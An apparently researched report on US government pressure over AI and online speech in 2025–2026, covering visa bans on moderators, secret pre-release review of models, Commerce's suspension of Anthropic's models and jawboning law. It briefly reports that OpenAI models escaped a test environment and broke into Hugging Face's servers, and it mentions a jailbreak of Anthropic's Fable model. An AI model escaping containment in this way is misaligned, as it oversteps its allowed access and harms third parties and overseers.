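Government counsel replied that the policy applied only to people who helped a foreign government censor, and that someone who merely argued for moderation "has nothing to fear". When Boasberg asked how the private researchers on the December list fitted that description, counsel said he didn't have the full records and that it wouldn't be fair to judge the policy by those five cases. The answer was damaging because the department had announced the five as examples of the policy and said it was ready to add more names.

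Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and called Breton "at most a closer case". He did not overturn any of the five bans or order the department to give anyone a visa. A narrower policy limited to officials might well survive a legal challenge.

The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case page by the coalition's lawyers, lists the policy as suspended since that ruling. It shows the two sides still arguing over what the order covers, and its list of filings includes no appeal.

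### What is known about AI companies' staff

The documented harm is to researchers. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, told the court that she censored her own writing and considered the risk of detention when weighing speaking invitations, even those within the United States. Another member of the coalition skipped its 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry. Some members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website. The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and planned two parallel summits, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

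None of these accounts comes from an AI company's trust and safety team, and there is no public case of an AI company losing a recruit because of the cable. But Boasberg wrote that a permanent resident on a platform's trust and safety team could reasonably fear for their status, and the Integrity Institute, an association of trust and safety workers, filed a brief supporting the coalition. Both suggest the worry is widespread, but they don't show how many people changed jobs or stayed abroad.

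The policy still poses a risk to AI safety. A consular officer who reads "trust and safety, AI company" on a LinkedIn profile can't tell whether the applicant wrote rules about election claims or stopped people from using a chatbot to make child abuse images or nerve agents. "Compliance" is broader still and could describe someone who checks customers against sanctions lists. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America’s Adversaries* (2025) warned that the cable would make propaganda easier for Russia, Iran and China. The policy's suspension makes that prediction harder to test.

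### The European reply

Breton compared the bans to McCarthyism. He pointed out that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 member states had voted for the DSA, according to NTD's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Former EU Commissioner, Activists Over Alleged Censorship*. France and Germany condemned the bans as intimidation. According to the Express Tribune, European governments argued on safety grounds that regulation and outside monitoring had made technology companies do more about illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. The Commission says the DSA applies only in the EU and doesn't tell platforms which lawful opinions to remove.

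Boasberg cites a Washington Post report that the State Department's own review had found "no evidence" of EU member states overreaching under the DSA to censor online content. This gives Europe some support, but the finding is about national governments. Jordan's main target is the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms itself.

Both Europe and the United States have politicians on each side of the dispute. Christine Anderson, a German nationalist in the European Parliament, told Brussels Signal that Congress was "right to push back" against European rules. In March 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on Jordan's committee, told members of the same parliament that Republican claims of European censorship were overblown and a distraction from violations of free speech in the United States.

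Breton's point about the vote is a good answer to the charge that unelected officials invented the DSA, but it doesn't address the complaint of an American who had no vote on the law and whose posts came under TikTok's new rules. Europeans could make the same complaint about Washington. If a developer changes its model's training to satisfy President Trump's purchasing rule on ideological bias, people in Warsaw and Madrid, who had no vote on that rule, will get the changed model too.

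## Government review of AI models before release in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the threat of hacking led the Trump administration to begin reviewing AI models before their release, a policy it had resisted since taking office. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious software flaws and exploit them largely by itself. The company gave it to selected partners instead of the public, according to The Information. Mondaq, a legal news site, says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the policy change.

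According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. By August the White House had a written procedure for reviewing new models but would not publish it. Critics feared that officials could use a secret review to hold back a model because they disliked its answers.

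### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

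A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners". These outside organisations get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to those partners, not to the public. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government thinks the model is too dangerous to release.

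Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of models. But he left intact the powers agencies already had under other laws, and gave companies no new right they could enforce in court. Developers therefore had a promise that this order would not be used to require permission, but it did not protect them from such a requirement under another law.

CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers before the order, so the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) slightly overstated its novelty in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order changed who was in charge. Section 3 gives leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, and only a consulting role to Commerce, CAISI's parent department. The Senate Commerce Committee had earlier accused CISA, the cybersecurity agency, of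 censorship.

### The directive to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

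Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

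If Anthropic's account is complete, the directive is hard to justify, because it removed one product for an ability that competing products also had. But Anthropic was the company under restriction, and officials may have known more than they told it. Reuters reported a broader worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the most likely basis is a 2018 export law. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing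 weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about computer chip sales to China, but it had never sent one as broad as this, which applied to any foreigner anywhere.

Commerce relaxed the ban in stages, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, among other commitments, according to DW. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said in a post on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use "alignment" for a model's tendency to do what its developers intend. Lutnick may have meant that, or just that the company was now cooperating. The word could also cover a model's opinions,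 though the commitments in his letter were about security.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly, but wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The day before, chief executive Sam Altman had written in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

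The White House rejected that description. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which followed the next day. An official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models. The official said Trump's order barred mandatory licensing. But the order only states that its own section on models does not authorise licensing, and Commerce had just used some other authority to take two models off the market.

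The government's records support Altman's description better than the official's. In October the government listed 28 messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo. Officials said they drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The government was therefore reviewing names, though companies may have been free to ignore its answers.

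### The unpublished framework and the records suit

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early access. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe its contents, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The next day White House staff went over it with invited companies. Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

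From the outside, the framework appears to be about hacking. Stanciuc (2026) described it that way in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, and the order doesn't mention political content. But in October, Conner (2026) listed some basic facts that were missing in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests depend on such sharing.

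Secrecy also gives the invited companies an advantage, because a large company that has seen the rules can design its next model to comply with them. A small company may break a rule before learning that it exists. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published.

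Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. It wanted the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the programme, but did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It argued that the matter was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the rules would soon be out of date.

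The suit also contrasted the government with the companies. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research their own analysis. Those evaluators could not know whether the government's framework included tests for that kind of failure.

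On 15 September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had sent 132 pages of records, which he thought revealed the framework only "very partly". The same day, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government replied to the narrower request on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the reply as a refusal to produce key documents despite the agreement reached in September.

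According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It listed them as follows:

- **The framework.** This is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **A draft executive order.** The draft is dated 24 May, three days after Trump had refused to sign an earlier version, and it includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government offered it as the record that covers the legal basis for the framework.
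- **Messages to AI companies.** These are the 28 messages about trusted partners, which run from 25 June to 17 September.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's refusal to release the framework as of 6 November, and the framework remains unpublished. A judge would have some reason to question the government's decision to withhold it partly under the exemption for national security secrets. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

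### The administration's case for secrecy

In its October letter, the government said disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, on the confidentiality of business information, and on privileges that protect a president's communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

The grounds for secrecy are strongest for the tests, since developers could train their models to pass any hacking tasks that the NSA published. Publishing the threshold would show a foreign intelligence service roughly what American officials consider dangerous, and a developer could avoid review by keeping its model just below the threshold.

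There is also a decent argument for keeping the partners' names secret. An attacker could use a list of the banks and utilities with early access to a powerful security tool to work out which ones lack it. Because the scheme is voluntary, the government depends on what developers choose to hand over, and they might stop sharing their customer lists if a competitor could obtain them through a records request.

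The argument is much weaker for the procedure. Protect Democracy had already excluded the tests and the threshold, and the government had already shown the framework to companies that operate worldwide. Officials claimed they could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. It is hard to believe that seven pages on a voluntary scheme contain no sentence safe to publish, such as one explaining how a company requests a review or how long the government has to answer.

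### The fear of a political review

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the clearest account of how officials might abuse pre-release review. It says it is "easy to imagine" the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It also imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

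The critics have reasons for their distrust. Trump had already objected to the political content of AI models in his 2025 order on "woke" AI, and the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

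But neither organisation identifies a decision that depended on a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress presents its examples as hypothetical and concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". Protect Democracy's history of events from June to August contains no such case either, though an example would have greatly helped its suit. The reported reasons for the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI concerned security, and none of these accounts contains evidence that officials asked either company to change what a model said about politics.

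This lack of evidence is less reassuring because the government is withholding letters and emails. A demand about content would most likely have been made there or in an unrecorded phone call. A company waiting for permission to sell its main product would also have little reason to complain in public.

The suspicion that Commerce punished Anthropic as a company is somewhat better supported, because Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration and the directive gave no details. Just Security reported speculation of this kind in June. OpenAI's experience two weeks later counts against it, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from that experience that Anthropic would not be the only company treated this way. Still, OpenAI received a request about a model it had not yet launched, while Anthropic was ordered to withdraw models already in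 use. That difference might reflect hostility, or only that Fable was already public when officials heard about the jailbreak.

### The gatekeeper argument of 2024, compared

In December 2024, Jim Jordan's staff warned that the US AI Safety Institute's early access to models would make the government a gatekeeper. Critics of the 2026 review make nearly the same argument about a Republican administration.

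| Step in the argument | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Federal review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials see models before the public | Agreements with two developers | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model |
| Companies can't safely refuse | They might have feared future regulation | Commerce had shut off one developer's models ten days after the order |
| Officials can delay a release | No power to do so | Two models suspended; a third limited at the government's request |
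| The criteria could cover lawful opinions | The institute's published tests did not, but its parent agency's guidance mentioned misinformation | The order mentions only cyber capabilities; the framework is secret |
| The public can't see the influence | Officials announced the agreements and published some test results | The directive, the framework and the partners' names are unpublished |
| Officials asked for a change to a lawful political answer | No documented case | No documented case |

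The coercion argument is much stronger now, because OpenAI's managers had just watched the government disable their main rival's best models when it asked them to limit their own launch. They may also have had other reasons to agree, but they had seen what could happen if they refused.

The argument about content was slightly stronger in 2024, because the staff could at least cite NIST's guidance on bias and misinformation. The 2026 order contains no such language, so a critic has to rely on Trump's purchasing rule on ideological bias, a separate policy with its own procedures.

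The events of June also show a limit to the staff's advice that Congress should avoid needless AI regulation so as not to give officials leverage. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, Commerce got its leverage from an export law passed in 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. With no AI law in place, officials used this broad older power over AI models, without the limits that a law written for the purpose might have set.

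Anyone who accepted the 2024 argument should therefore find the 2026 review more alarming, at least for the pressure it puts on companies. Those who dismissed that argument because nobody could show a request to change a lawful answer should admit that this evidence is still missing. They can still object to the review because officials have stopped releases, which the old institute could not do.

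### Telling a capability test from a content test

Suppose NSA testers give a model a copy of a hospital's computer network and tell it to break in. The model either succeeds or fails. If the testers instead ask it whether the president's deportation policy is legal, and mark it down for its answer, they are judging an opinion. Anyone watching could easily tell which test took place, but outsiders can't tell if the review is secret.

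The two are also harder to separate in practice than the hospital example suggests. The government was apparently concerned about Fable's safeguards, so officials wanted the model to be better at refusing. The training and filters that make it refuse also shape its political answers, so officials who may ask for a stronger filter against hacking could use the same channel to ask for other filters.

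Published criteria would help by limiting the subjects a review could cover. The government could announce that it tests only for hacking, describe the types of task and explain what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, while keeping the tasks and the threshold secret. A developer asked about its model's answers on immigration would then know that the question was outside the review. Trump's order partly does this by naming cyber capabilities, but only the companies that have read the framework know whether the framework adds anything.

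If Commerce had publicly named the export law as its legal authority, a court could check the decision against that law. A judge could ask whether a jailbreak had anything to do with weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot's views on abortion plainly have nothing to do with such weapons.

Criteria and legal authority don't prevent pretext, since an official who disliked a model's politics could still fail it on hacking risk. Requiring written reasons would be a better protection. Commerce would then have had to explain why it suspended Fable but left GPT-5.5 on sale, even though Anthropic said GPT-5.5 had the same ability. The department could put sensitive details in a secret annex for the company and congressional committees. Over several releases, someone with access to the reasons could check whether officials treated similar models alike.

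The company would also need a fast way to appeal, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy doesn't rule out a hearing. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own products, still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was set out in law and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

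The choice of trusted partners needs separate rules because it isn't a test of a model. An official could run every hacking test honestly and still give political allies a few weeks' head start with a powerful system. Under the order, early access is meant to support secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A published rule limiting access to organisations that defend such infrastructure would exclude both party committees, and the government could apply it without naming individual banks.

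## When government pressure on an AI company breaks the law

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order in June 2026, but officials more often just ask a company for what they want. In *The JAWBONE Act*, Calvert (2026) considers this informal pressure more harmful than a law that restricts speech, because people can see a law and quickly challenge it in court. But officials have good reasons to talk to companies. The First Amendment allows them to inform, criticise and make requests, but not to use threats to make a company suppress speech that the government couldn't lawfully suppress itself.

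### Persuasion and coercion

The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission couldn't ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions to the state's attorney general. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books to anyone, including adults.

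Four publishers sued and won. The Court rejected Rhode Island's argument that distributors were free to ignore the commission, writing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved a more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

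All nine justices agreed that the conduct the NRA alleged would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and punish real insurance violations, but she couldn't use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views. The case had not reached trial, so the Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

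Courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. They usually consider four factors, none of which is decisive:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- the official's power over the company;
- whether the company perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

### What *Murthy* left undecided

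Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, about the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users wanted an injunction, a court order against future pressure. To have standing, the right to bring such a case, they had to show that a particular official would probably soon cause a platform to suppress their speech, and that an injunction would help prevent that.

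The Court held, six to three, that they had not shown this. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts about Covid-19 and had removed some before the officials contacted them. By the time of the lawsuit, the White House had also largely stopped pressing them. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The three dissenters thought that one plaintiff had standing and that officials had probably violated her rights.

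The decision therefore left open whether the Biden administration's pressure was illegal. It did show how hard such a case is to win, and winning would be even harder for a chatbot user who never learns that an official interfered.

The case returned to the lower courts, where the Trump administration was now the one defending it, and ended in a settlement in March 2026. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), Judge Terry Doughty accepted a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube into censoring protected speech. It protects only the plaintiffs and lasts ten years, although the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University describes the bar as permanent. The decree names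 none of the agencies that test AI models.

Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general. DiResta (2026) responds in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the decree contains no such finding by a judge and no admission by the government. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, has a stake in the matter but is right about what a settlement can prove. This one proves even less than most, because the administration that agreed to it shared the plaintiffs' view of the facts. Techdirt also calls the settlement a manufactured win in *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory*.

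### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The rule against coercion applies only if the speech is protected, and courts have not settled whether a model's output qualifies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the company left those choices to an AI system.

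A federal judge in Florida faced the question more directly in May 2025. A mother had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

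The law is clearer when a person uses AI to say something. In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election deepfakes. The man who brought the case had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, and he was plainly the speaker, whatever software he used.

A chatbot's ranking of presidents falls between these cases. A developer's rule about how its chatbot should discuss politicians looks like an editorial choice. But if the ranking comes from patterns in the training data that nobody chose, the developer has a weaker claim that the ranking is its own speech. Users still have an interest in receiving the answer without an official's interference. That interest may be the stronger ground for protecting the answer, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company intended the answer.

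### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

In June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

On 9 July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, he accused Copilot of ranking Trump "dead last" (Missouri Attorney General, 2025), but according to the test the letter cites, Copilot had not done so.

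Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, which bans deception in selling goods and services. He argued that the companies had misled customers because they presented their chatbots as neutral sources of fact and the ranking was false. His evidence included Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. He also suggested that a company could lose its "safe harbor" if its chatbot gave biased answers, meaning Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

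The theory fails because there is no correct order of presidents for a company to misstate. Moving the embassy is only an argument for ranking Trump higher. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, makes this point and also rejects the argument about Section 230. That law covers content from other people, and whether it protects a chatbot's own answer doesn't depend on the answer being neutral.

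Bailey would have had a better case if a company had advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to disparage Trump. He asked for records that might reveal such an instruction, but he had no evidence that one existed. Consumer law can apply to AI. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* notes that in the same week Massachusetts got $2.5 million from a student lender it had accused of using models that put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A state can measure the effect of a loan decision and challenge it without judging a political opinion.

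By the four factors, the letters look much more like coercion than persuasion:

- **Words and tone.** The letter to Microsoft asks for "voluntary compliance", but the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* calls the letters formal demands. In it, Bailey promises to "aggressively push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President".
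- **Power.** Bailey could investigate the companies and sue them under the law he cited.
- **Perceived threat.** The companies did not say publicly how they understood the letters.
- **Adverse consequences.** He said the answers "may very well violate Missouri law" and raised the loss of immunity.

The best argument for Bailey is that he asked for documents and did not order anyone to rank Trump higher. But one of his four demands was for every record explaining why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably, so it was easy to see that a more favourable ranking would have avoided the letter. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor, told Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that he could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how products "speak about or rank President Trump".

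A company might still have struggled to get a court to intervene early. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Twitter had sued too soon over the Texas attorney general's demand for records, because he had not yet tried to enforce it. But in 2025 another appeals court upheld an order blocking a similar Texas demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, on the ground that the demand was retaliation for the group's journalism.

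None of the four companies is known to have sued. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not answer Platformer's questions. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists no later step, and Bailey left for the FBI that September. Evelyn Douek, another law professor, told Platformer that the legal rule doesn't matter much if companies find it politically safer to appease officials. She also said officials can use such demands to obtain embarrassing emails.

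Missouri had complained in *Murthy* that federal officials were using informal pressure to control what private companies published. Bailey's letter cites that lawsuit as the reason for his concern, but he was using the same kind of pressure.

### The same test applied to four other acts

Most of the government actions that critics have called censorship of AI look weaker as legal cases than Missouri's letters.

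| Act | Words and tone | Power over the company | Perceived threat | Adverse consequences | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's voluntary framework | General advice | None at NIST; some states give it legal effect | Little evidence | None from NIST | Lawful |
| 2024 testing agreements | Negotiated terms | None at the institute; some in its parent department | No public evidence | None known | Lawful |
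| Congressional letters of March 2025 | Request for records | Subpoena, then contempt | Plausible, after recent subpoenas | No stated penalty known | Probably lawful |
| Procurement rule on ideological bias | Binding contract terms | Full control over its own purchases | Openly stated | Termination and removal costs | Lawful for the government's copy; doubtful beyond it |

NIST offers the advice in its framework to everyone, so it isn't a request about any particular answer, and the agency can't fine a company for ignoring it. Under *Vullo*, a company's nervousness about federal advice isn't enough to make the advice illegal without something a reasonable person would take as a threat. But if an official at the Federal Trade Commission, for example, told a developer to follow NIST's advice on "information integrity" or face an investigation, that threat could be illegal even though the framework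 is not.

The US AI Safety Institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but no power to punish them. Its parent, the Commerce Department, could require safety reports at the time, which is a reason to consider the context as well as the institute's own powers. But there is no known threat and no known request to change a lawful political answer, and a court would need at least some evidence of a threat to find coercion.

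In his letters to the sixteen companies, Representative Jim Jordan asked for records, not for changes to their models' answers. In 2023 a federal appeals court found no coercion in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren urging Amazon to stop promoting a book with false claims about Covid-19. This was partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon. Jordan had more power because he chaired a committee that issued subpoenas. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes genuine investigations. A company would therefore find it hard to sue even if a letter's real purpose was to intimidate.

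The four factors are less useful in procurement because a buyer may openly threaten to stop buying. Courts instead ask whether a condition on the money governs only what the government is paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad must have a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide how the groups spent the money but couldn't use it to dictate what they professed as their own belief.

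By that reasoning, an agency may require a neutral system prompt in the chatbot its employees use, but it probably may not require the company to give the public's chatbot the same political outlook. Conditions on training are harder to judge because they can also change the public's model. No court has decided whether such a condition applies only to the product the government is buying. A vendor that lost a contract for criticising the president would have a simpler case, since the Supreme Court held in 1996 that governments generally may not punish contractors for speaking on public issues.

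### The JAWBONE Act

Even someone with good evidence of federal coercion has little chance of compensation today. An 1871 law lets people sue state officials for damages when they violate constitutional rights, which is how the NRA could sue Vullo. No such law covers federal officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let people sue them for damages over First Amendment retaliation without a law authorizing such suits. Plaintiffs can mostly seek only an injunction, which requires more than past harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* points out that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office or administrations change.

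Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 to fill this gap. Cruz cited CISA under Biden as his example, and Wyden cited Trump's threats against cable companies over late-night shows.

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would make it illegal for a federal agency or employee to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into a "content action". For an AI system, a content action means adding, changing or removing lawful expression in its output, or limiting a person's use of it. To "coerce" means to take harmful action, threaten it or imply that it is possible. Courts would weigh eight factors, including most of those in *Vullo*. They would also consider whether the message was private, whether it included a disclaimer that it lacked legal force, and whether the company acted against its own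 policies.

Anyone harmed by a violation, including a user, could sue, and a state attorney general could sue on residents' behalf. A successful plaintiff could get compensation, legal costs and a court order to correct the violation, but not punitive damages. The government would normally pay for an employee's defence and any award against them. An employee who had acted in a "willful and wanton manner" would lose that protection and have to repay the defence costs.

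The bill also helps plaintiffs who can't yet prove what happened. If the government asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge may allow up to 30 days to gather evidence, and 30 more for good cause. That might have helped a plaintiff who suspected that an official was behind a chatbot's answer but had no emails to show it.

The ban has three exceptions, which the official would have to prove:

- lawful investigation or enforcement that doesn't violate the First Amendment;
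- action under a court warrant;
- directions about an agency's own official use of a service or AI system.

The exception for official use should cover a neutral system prompt in a federal chatbot, but it probably wouldn't cover pressure to retrain the version the public uses. The bill applies only to federal officials, so the companies that Missouri wrote to could not have used it to sue the state's attorney general. He could use it to sue a federal agency over a chatbot's answers.

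The bill has unusually broad support. The American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Tax Reform back it, and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Senate to pass it quickly in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee approved it 18 to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. It then needed to pass the full Senate and the House. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

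### Could an ordinary safety test lead to a lawsuit?

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that "the employee could be sued", because there are no federal standards for AI and so the exception for law enforcement would not apply.

She is partly right. Anyone can file a lawsuit, and the employee might face weeks of evidence-gathering before a judge dismissed it. But the bill bans coercion, and a request without an express or implied threat isn't coercion. Federal law already restricts secret information about producing enriched uranium, though it doesn't forbid a general explanation like one in an encyclopedia.

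Suppose a tester at the federal centre formerly known as CAISI tells a developer that its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and recommends a stronger filter. The developer adds the filter, which also blocks a biology student's harmless question, and the student sues. The answer the student didn't get may be lawful expression, and a filter that removes it would count as a content action. But the student would still have to prove that the tester coerced the company or tried to. A factual finding from an office with no regulatory power, sent with a disclaimer, should be legally safe.

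The student would also need standing to sue. Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech, but Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of a real injury that the defendant caused. If the developer would have added the filter anyway, the student, like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, would have trouble showing that the government caused the injury.

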